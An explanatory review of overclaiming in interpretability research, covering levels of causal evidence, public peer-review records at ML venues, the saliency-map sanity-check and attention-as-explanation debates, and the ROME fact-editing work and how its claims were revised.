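# Overclaiming in interpretability research, and how peer review, replication and critique correct it

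## What interpretability papers claim and who checks them

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Nobody can tell just by looking at the weights why a language model answered one question and refused another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the reason in the network's internal parts and the computations they carry out. Engineers already use their results to try to steer models, detect when they make things up and audit them for safety.

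An overclaim is a statement that goes beyond what the reported evidence can support, whether or not it later proves true. Several of the best-known results in interpretability included overclaims. They are easy to make in this field partly because many of its methods produce pictures. Morcos and Leavitt argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that a striking picture creates a strong feeling of comprehension even when it misrepresents the network. They also complained that researchers too seldom stated a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

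### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in numbers from the units before it, adds them up according to its weights and passes on a single number, called its activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information between words. While the model processes one word, each head computes how strongly to draw on each of the earlier words and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them.

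Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single recognisable thing, while polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as a programming keyword, a French article and the names of rivers. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. If the hypothesis is right, individual neurons are often the wrong objects to inspect.

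### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a chatbot refuses some requests, and a researcher studying it claims that a certain layer "detects" harmful ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example, which shows how much the meaning of such a claim can depend on its verb.

The weakest reading is that the layer correlates with the behaviour. The researcher collects prompts, marks each by whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied (y = 0), records the layer's activations h, and trains a small classifier, or probe, to predict y from h. If the probe works, then p(y | h) differs from p(y), so knowing the activations changes the odds of a refusal. Joshi and colleagues hold that this result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because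 an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both this layer and the refusal. For example, if most of the harmful prompts contained violent words, a probe could predict refusal from a layer that encoded only vocabulary.

A stronger reading is that changing the layer changes the behaviour. Here the researcher has to intervene, and a standard way to do so is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation from one run of a network with that from another run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out the usual recipe. Take a clean prompt that the model refuses and a "corrupted" version, nearly the same, that it answers. Run the model on both. Then run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component k with its value from the clean run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The score for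 that component is

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

where M is the model and F measures the behaviour, for instance the gap between the model's scores for beginning its reply with "Sorry" and with "Sure". A large score means that the patch restored much of the refusal.

That is causal evidence, but only about the prompts, the patch and the measure that the researcher chose. Lan and colleagues warn that the corrupted prompt can push activations outside their normal range, which produces spurious scores, and that switching F from raw scores to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components. Success on the tested prompts also doesn't show how the layer will behave on a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal.

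The strongest reading is that the layer is the mechanism by which the network refuses. Claims of this strength usually concern a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. High patching scores for every component do not establish one. The circuit should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and each of its parts should be necessary. Lan and colleagues write the second condition, minimality, as

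$$F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \in C$$

where F_D here measures how far the circuit C departs from the full model on a set of prompts D. Removing any component must make the match worse. A circuit can meet this condition and still have rivals, since several different circuits may match the same behaviour equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable hypotheses an equivalence class, and they want authors to specify it.

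Their scheme comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose ladder of causal questions rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that in fact jailbroke it. Extending the answer beyond that one run of the network to other inputs requires a further model of how the parts interact. They argue that calling a circuit the key mediator of a behaviour tacitly relies on counterfactual answers, whereas the usual experiment shows only that switching the circuit off changed the output on the prompts tested.

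The gaps between the rungs have practical consequences. Joshi and colleagues describe probes that predict a concept accurately even though pushing the activations in the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. They also describe circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on the test set but which prove brittle on different data. They consider the objection that a method which works needs no guarantee about mechanisms. For example, researchers have taught chess grandmasters concepts extracted from a network, and have induced refusals by adding a vector to a model's activations. The objection holds for claims about usefulness, but it doesn't support claims about how the network computes its answer or show when the method will stop working.

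### Free interpretability, monosemanticity and causal faithfulness

Three kinds of claim recur in the disputes. The first, free interpretability, is the claim that a network's ordinary parts are already readable, or that a readable design performs as well as an ordinary one. It contradicts a common view that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, so that the best models will be the least intelligible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues against that view on the grounds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. This is a reason to think that networks can be understood, but testing whether interpretability is free requires measuring both performance and readability against those of a comparable ordinary network.

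Monosemanticity is the claim that a unit has one meaning. The unit may be a neuron or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The evidence is usually a set of inputs that activate the unit strongly, or a short description that predicts when it will activate on new text. Joshi and colleagues class the second kind of evidence as correlational, because a description can predict which texts activate a feature without showing what the feature does in the network. Descriptions can also score well on this prediction even for random structure. Hand-picked inputs are weaker evidence still. Morcos and Leavitt compared inspecting hand-picked pictures to a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they expect to see. Researchers also need to check for missed cases, since a feature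 that activates only on texts about its supposed concept may not activate on many other texts about it.

Causal faithfulness is the claim that an explanation describes the computation a network actually performs, not just a plausible one. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it depends on the intervention and the measure a researcher uses to test it. A heat map over a photograph can convince viewers without being faithful. A faithful explanation can also be hard to follow, since it might include thousands of components.

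Potts recommends going "claim by claim" instead of dismissing whole research areas. This also applies within a single paper, which can have both a careful measurement and an inflated title.

### What each place of publication leaves on record

Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and several of them manage peer review on a website called OpenReview. The conference, the year and whether the paper was accepted determine how much of the review process the public can read later.

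The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) makes most of its peer review public. Under the rules for its 2027 meeting, anonymous reviews are released to everyone on 29 October 2026. For the next two weeks, authors can reply and upload revisions, which software compares with the original, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. The reviewers then confer in private, and decisions are due on 9 December. Rejected and withdrawn papers stay online with their authors' names. Readers can therefore often trace a claim from the submitted version through a reviewer's objection to the final wording. Researchers can also use the open archive to study reviewing itself. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) analysed scores from two years of the conference before and after the authors' replies.

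Public reviews may not be thorough. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, a little over four per reviewer. The instructions tell authors that reviewers need not read the appendix, where control experiments often appear. In a post on the 2027 rules, the ICLR chairs consider correctness, meaning whether the main claims come with convincing evidence, more objective than significance, but they concede that verifying it can take a huge amount of work. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author on the conference's list of reviewers, and the chairs fear that a fast-growing field has too few people able to spot common mistakes in experimental design. During the 2026 process, somebody also widely shared leaked names of authors and reviewers, and ICLR reported harassment and attempted collusion, which is a reason for caution with the scores from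 that round.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, comes closest to reviewing papers specifically for overclaims. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, authors may run more experiments or claim less. Reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking novelty or impact, which removes one motive for exaggerating them. At least three reviewers read each paper, and their reports become public once all have arrived. TMLR keeps every paper public, including rejected, withdrawn and retracted ones, unless an editor rejects it before review. Published papers link to their reviews. One example is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field by Lee Sharkey and colleagues.

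Two other large conferences publish reviews mainly for papers they accept. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews and author discussion for accepted papers, and gives authors two weeks to opt in if their paper is rejected. Authors cannot revise during the discussion, so any softened claim first appears in the final version. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) followed much the same policy in 2025, when it first made reviews of accepted papers public, and it offers no such record for earlier papers. This matters for the history of overclaiming because when a reviewer's objection to an inflated claim led to a paper's rejection, there is usually no public record of it.

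Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much work on language models appears, keep most reviews closed. Their shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), collects reviews for research only when the people involved donate them. Under its *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026), the organisers may release donated material on a paper once it is accepted, but must keep material on other papers confidential for two years from submission.

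AI companies publish some of their most influential interpretability work on their own websites. Colleagues may have checked it carefully, and the company may have asked outsiders for comments, but no independent editor could reject it, and readers see only as much of the checking as the company chooses to post. Forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't ordinarily have referees either, but they do have public comments, which can arrive within hours and sometimes come from the people best placed to find a fault. Lan and colleagues regard these threads, along with Discord chats and private letters, as an existing form of continuous review, though much of it is scattered and some may be deleted. *The Alignment Journal*, which Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are setting up, would put editors in charge of reviewing in the same area.

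### Kinds of fault and kinds of check

An overclaim differs from an error and from fraud. If the probe in the refusal example does predict refusals, but the abstract says that the layer "decides" whether to refuse, that is an overclaim. If the reported accuracy is wrong because a bug let test prompts leak into the training data, that is an error. Inventing the accuracy would be fraud. Journals have formal remedies for errors and fraud. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow the editors to retract a paper whose findings are wrong, through misconduct or honest mistake, and require authors to list significant later changes in the paper itself. These remedies fit an overclaim badly because the numbers are correct and only the sentence about them is too strong. Other researchers often have to correct it in their own papers.

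Researchers can check a claim in several ways. A reproduction reruns the original code on the original data. A replication tests the same claim with new code, data or models, such as by looking for the refusal layer in another company's chatbot. A reanalysis keeps the original data or model and tests whether the conclusion follows, perhaps with a different measure or a missing control. Usage varies, and TMLR applies the word "reproducibility" to studies of how well a method generalises. It also warns that a class report that only reruns a published experiment may interest too few readers to be accepted. Rerunning the code is the least informative check for an overclaim, because sound code will return the same number, which was never in dispute. A reanalysis might instead run the same probe on a randomised baseline, a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe predicts refusals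 nearly as well there, its accuracy is weak evidence of anything the chatbot learned.

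## Saliency maps and attention weights, 2018 to 2023

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually a photograph, that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. If a network labels a picture as a junco, a small bird, the map might light up the bird's head and leave the branch dark. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For each pixel, it shows how much the network's score for "junco" would change if that pixel changed slightly:

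$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where x is the image and S is the score. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, and by 2018 researchers had proposed many refinements. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network to find the gradient, as usual, but replaces negative values with zero along the way, which gives more attractive pictures. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients over scaled versions of the image, from a blank baseline to the full picture. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage that still keeps track of position, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

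### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether such maps depend on the network at all. An edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image, needs neither a network nor training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. They proposed comparing a trained network's map with one from an untrained copy that has random weights. If the two maps look alike, the map is no evidence of what the network learned. Researchers later applied this randomised baseline to probes and sparse autoencoders.

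They tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. They replaced Inception's weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output, until no trained weights remained after 17 steps. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. After each step they drew the maps again and measured their similarity to the originals, for instance by rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels.

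The gradient and GradCAM maps changed along with the weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The result for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. An observer could still see the bird after several blocks were randomised. Each pixel's score has a sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the label. The rank correlation stayed high when it was calculated without the signs, but with them it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

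For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks could only guess on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should therefore look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps did look different. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for legitimate ones.

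They traced part of the problem to the design of the networks. In a toy network that slides one 3×3 filter across an image, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. Pixels in a uniform region share one pattern of activity and so have the same gradient, while edges have distinct patterns and stand out, even when the filter is random. Multiplying the gradient by the image also makes the map look misleadingly like the image. The background of an MNIST picture is zero, so the product is zero there too, and the digit shows up in the map almost regardless of the gradient.

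The abstract claims that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, since guided backpropagation did respond to the shuffled labels. The paper ends more modestly, with the hope that it is a stepping stone to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Two years later, Morcos and Leavitt overstated the result while themselves warning against loose conclusions. They wrote that "many" of the methods had produced nearly identical maps, although only the two guided methods had failed outright.

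NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) published the paper's reviews. The first reviewer describes the paper as a new set of criteria for evaluating visual explanations and notes that some existing approaches fail its "simple tests".

### Confounds in the randomisation tests

The argument over signs began before the conference, in June 2018, when Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, published *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*. The note replied to an earlier version of the finding and attributed it partly to the decision to ignore signs. The October version reports the results with and without signs, so its verdict on integrated gradients is mixed rather than negative.

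Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it because it determines the label. A good saliency method would then produce similar maps for both networks. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

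They put this in terms of Pearl's causal diagrams. The task T determines which trained model the researcher gets, and it also determines which images x the researcher looks at, so it confounds the comparison between trained and untrained models. The remedy is to compare the maps within each task and then average over the tasks that could have produced the image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

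where M_t is a model trained on task t, M′ is the random one, and E is the saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues had in effect included only ordinary tasks in this sum.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they removed the bottom half of some MNIST digits, 50% of the total, and the network had to tell which were damaged. In another, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a chosen group of five classes determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation maps clearly differed between trained and random networks, and the trained networks' maps highlighted the correct object. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer guided backpropagation.

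Yona and Greenfeld's result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It leaves open how much a guided map shows about a network trained on ordinary photographs, where the original result still holds. Their evidence is also more limited than that of Adebayo and colleagues, who measured similarity because they distrusted judgements by eye. Yona and Greenfeld examined two methods and showed the differences in example pictures. Both groups agree that a method that ignores the model is useless for explaining it.

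The other main reply concerns how researchers score the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) began by blurring the 30 image regions that each method ranked highest, one after another, and recording how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. Guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this measure, although it scored below all three in the randomisation test.

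They blamed noise for part of the reversal. A common score for the similarity of two maps is the structural similarity index. For each patch of the image, it multiplies a term that compares the average values of the two maps by a term s that measures whether they vary together:

$$s(A, B) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here A and B are the same patch in the two maps, var is the variance within each, cov is the covariance between them, and c is a constant. Lower similarity counts as a better result. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and the score is close to its minimum, so a method that produced random maps would do very well on the test. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives noisy gradient maps an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

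Their remaining objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers, which are still trained, filter out a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should barely change in that case.

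Strong activations tend to survive too. Suppose that one group of units is at least K times as active as another group of the same size, and that both feed into a unit with random weights. Binder and colleagues show that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger one with a probability given by the tail of a Cauchy distribution, which for equal groups is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan K$$

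For K = 10 this is about 3%, so bright regions in the last trained layer will usually stay bright in the map, regardless of the random layers above it.

These arguments are strong against using the randomisation test to rank methods, which is how Binder and colleagues use them. They still accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map responds to randomisation at all. The argument from trained lower layers cannot apply once every layer is random, yet Adebayo and colleagues saw guided backpropagation maps persist even then. Yona and Greenfeld's point about single-object images may explain that case better. Several of Binder's co-authors also had a stake in the outcome, because they invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test and well in the blurring test. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring is also imperfect, because it produces partly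 implausible images and its results depend on how the researcher alters the images.

### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights seemed to offer an explanation free of charge, because the network computes them anyway. The dispute that began in 2019 mostly concerned small text classifiers built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers h_t, called a hidden state, for each word t. An attention layer gives each word a weight α_t, and the weights add up to one. The output depends on the weighted average

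$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

Researchers often coloured the words of an input by attention weight and presented the result, at least implicitly, as the reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, and one of them admitted he had followed it himself.

They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, tweets about drug side effects and reading-comprehension questions.

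For the first property, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. It was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes when telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and 0.47 and 0.38 when spotting diabetes in discharge summaries. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately, the correlations in the classification tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. A likely reason is that a BiLSTM's hidden state for one word carries information from the words around it, so a heavy weight on "was" can reflect a nearby "waste".

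The abstract describes attention and gradient-based importance as "frequently uncorrelated". The table's caption is more accurate in stating that correlation "does tend to exist, just weakly". For the film reviews, the correlation was statistically significant in at least 99% of cases.

The experiments on the second property became better known. Jain and Wallace took a trained model, kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. Often the output barely moved. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched for adversarial weights, as different as possible from the originals but with almost the same output. In its simplest form the search is

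$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}[\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(x,\tilde\alpha), \hat y(x,\hat\alpha)] \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of attention weights and can't exceed about 0.69. TVD measures the change in the prediction, which the search capped at 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In many cases the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals. For the negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. In the positive diabetes cases, moving attention away from a few telltale words did change the output, probably because those words determine the diagnosis.

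Jain and Wallace listed reasons for caution about their results: the attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights by itself, a prediction might have several valid explanations, and they had tried only a few kinds of attention. They concluded that the power of attention to explain predictions was "at best, questionable", a considerably weaker claim than their title, "Attention is not Explanation".

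### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but criticized the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown a model that would produce the adversarial weights. They also had a lot of freedom in choosing them. An average IMDb review has 179 weights, and a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights produced that number.

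Wiegreffe and Pinter first published this argument as a blog post. Jain and Wallace joined the discussion online, then posted a revised paper in which they addressed some of the criticisms and thanked both critics. Wiegreffe and Pinter in turn thanked them for releasing code good enough to build on. Both papers appeared at computational linguistics conferences, where reviews mostly stay closed, so this exchange is the more useful public record of how the claim changed.

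Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the yes-or-no classification tasks. They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by forcing them to weight every word equally. On the two tasks that sorted news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling the weights could not have mattered there, so they dropped both tasks. Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, but for negative diabetes cases it varied so much that the adversarial differences looked less impressive.

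They then used attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify important words, they should improve this network's predictions. In the fourth test, they trained complete adversarial models to match an ordinary model's predictions while making their attention weights as different from that model's as possible. They used these weights to guide the simpler network too. The F1 scores were as follows.

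| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's attention | Simple network, adversarial attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Ordinary attention was a better guide than equal weights on all four tasks, while adversarial attention was usually a poor guide. The anaemia result is an outlier, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the skewed data and to a few indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid.

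The fourth test still supports much of what Jain and Wallace suspected, because the adversarial models exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that these models are less extreme than the weights Jain and Wallace found for each text separately, but their full results include an IMDb model whose attention differed from the ordinary model's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the ordinary model's. Weights trained with the same setting scored only 0.700 when used to guide the simple network. Since the weights worked well in their own model but poorly as guides, the guiding test seems to measure whether attention points at words that are informative in general, rather than whether it reflects how a particular model reached its answer.

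Other experiments mostly counted against attention as a faithful explanation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed words in order of supposed importance and measured how soon the model's decision flipped. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient did better than ranking them by attention alone, according to the summary in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way to train models that put little attention on chosen words but demonstrably rely on them.

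### What counts as a faithful explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the definition of explanation. On some accounts, an explanation only has to be a plausible story about a decision, as when people rationalise what they have done. Several different stories can then be acceptable, so adversarial weights prove little. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and on that definition adversarial weights are a real problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this, and wrote that their own results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) presents their position as a warning against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and a recommendation to test each task separately.

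Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They considered it dangerous to confuse the two. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

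They also stated the assumptions researchers had been relying on. Jain and Wallace's adversarial search rests on the assumption that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation that differs between such cases is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries rest more on the assumption that two models reason the same way if they make the same predictions. Both assumptions are debatable, since two networks could reach the same answers in different ways, and their explanations should then differ.

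Jacovi and Goldberg recommended that human judgement play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and perform better, even though the highlights would not explain its decisions. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) measured whether attention maps increased people's trust and reliance. Its negative result concerns the maps' usefulness to people, not their faithfulness, so the title is broader than the result supports.

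Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that the debate treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to use. On this view neither title was a sensible claim, because each gave a single answer for attention in general.

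### Saliency and attention in 2025 and 2026

Saliency maps remain in wide use. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 18% concerned saliency maps and other feature attribution, almost as many as mechanistic interpretability at 19%. The paper also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 70.6% used feature attribution, in 16 versions. Only 29.4% had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, and 23.5% either did not check faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, but it suggests that years of criticism had changed practice less than one might expect.

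Researchers now routinely use the randomisation test, but they sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and applies Adebayo and colleagues' test to them. The maps change when the model's weights are randomised, which the paper says suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows, because random noise would also pass.

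*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews the debate over attention and notes that both sides had argued mainly from experiments, while later work found that the answer depends heavily on the task. Researchers still measure attention in large language models, sometimes with an explicit warning about its limits. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, examines why models use a word the prompt told them to avoid. Average attention to the forbidden word was almost the same when the model failed (0.011) as when it succeeded (0.012). The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate which information the model uses.

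## Locating and editing facts in language models

One of the best-known claims in mechanistic interpretability is about where a language model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that recalling a fact depends on a few computations in the model's middle layers, and that changing the weights there can change the fact the model recalls.

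They studied GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a hidden state for each token at each layer. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and a feed-forward module, or MLP, to the hidden state. The MLP processes each token separately and has two weight matrices. Earlier researchers had proposed that these matrices work like a memory, in which the first produces a "key" that identifies the input and the second returns the associated "value".

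### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs of the model. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the first run, the researcher records every hidden state. In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, so the model loses information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly. In the third, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one hidden state, at token i and layer l, with its value from the first run. The effect of that state is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer compared with the second run. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states matter.

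Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was the earlier site, where restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

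In another experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but froze the MLPs at that token in their noisy condition. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. This suggests that the MLPs in between do something necessary with the information about the subject. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle MLP takes in the subject and adds properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the combined information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

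Causal tracing measures activations during a run, but a fact has to persist in the weights between runs. To test whether the middle MLPs store facts, Meng et al. tried to write new ones there.

### The ROME edit

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns each key k into a value v. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key for the subject and a value for the new answer. The key k\* is the output of the MLP's first stage at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. An optimisation then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. The new matrix is

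$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the new matrix returns the new value for the subject's key. C summarises the keys found in ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact to test its editing method, ROME. CounterFact is a set of 21,919 false statements, with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects that the edit should not affect. After single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 100% of cases on the original prompt and 96.4% on paraphrases. It preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of the similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning matched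 ROME on the original prompt, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

Meng and colleagues also edited at many combinations of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how". That claim goes further than the experiment, because agreement between two averages doesn't show that tracing finds where the model stores a particular fact.

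### From "knowledge" to "associations"

A preprint from early 2022 was titled *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. Its abstract distinguished neurons for "knowing an abstract fact" from neurons for "saying a concrete word", and reported that experiments confirmed the distinction. It also described ROME's editing performance as state of the art.

For the version that NeurIPS published later that year, Meng and colleagues replaced "knowledge" with "associations" in the title and dropped the contrast between knowing and saying from the abstract. They also replaced the claim of state-of-the-art performance with a more specific one, that ROME kept its edits both general and specific on CounterFact while other methods sacrificed one or the other. They added a standard benchmark on which ROME did not come first. It scored 88.1% on paraphrases, against 99.3% for a rival trained on that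 benchmark's data. In a new human evaluation, 15 volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from a fine-tuned model, but somewhat less fluent.

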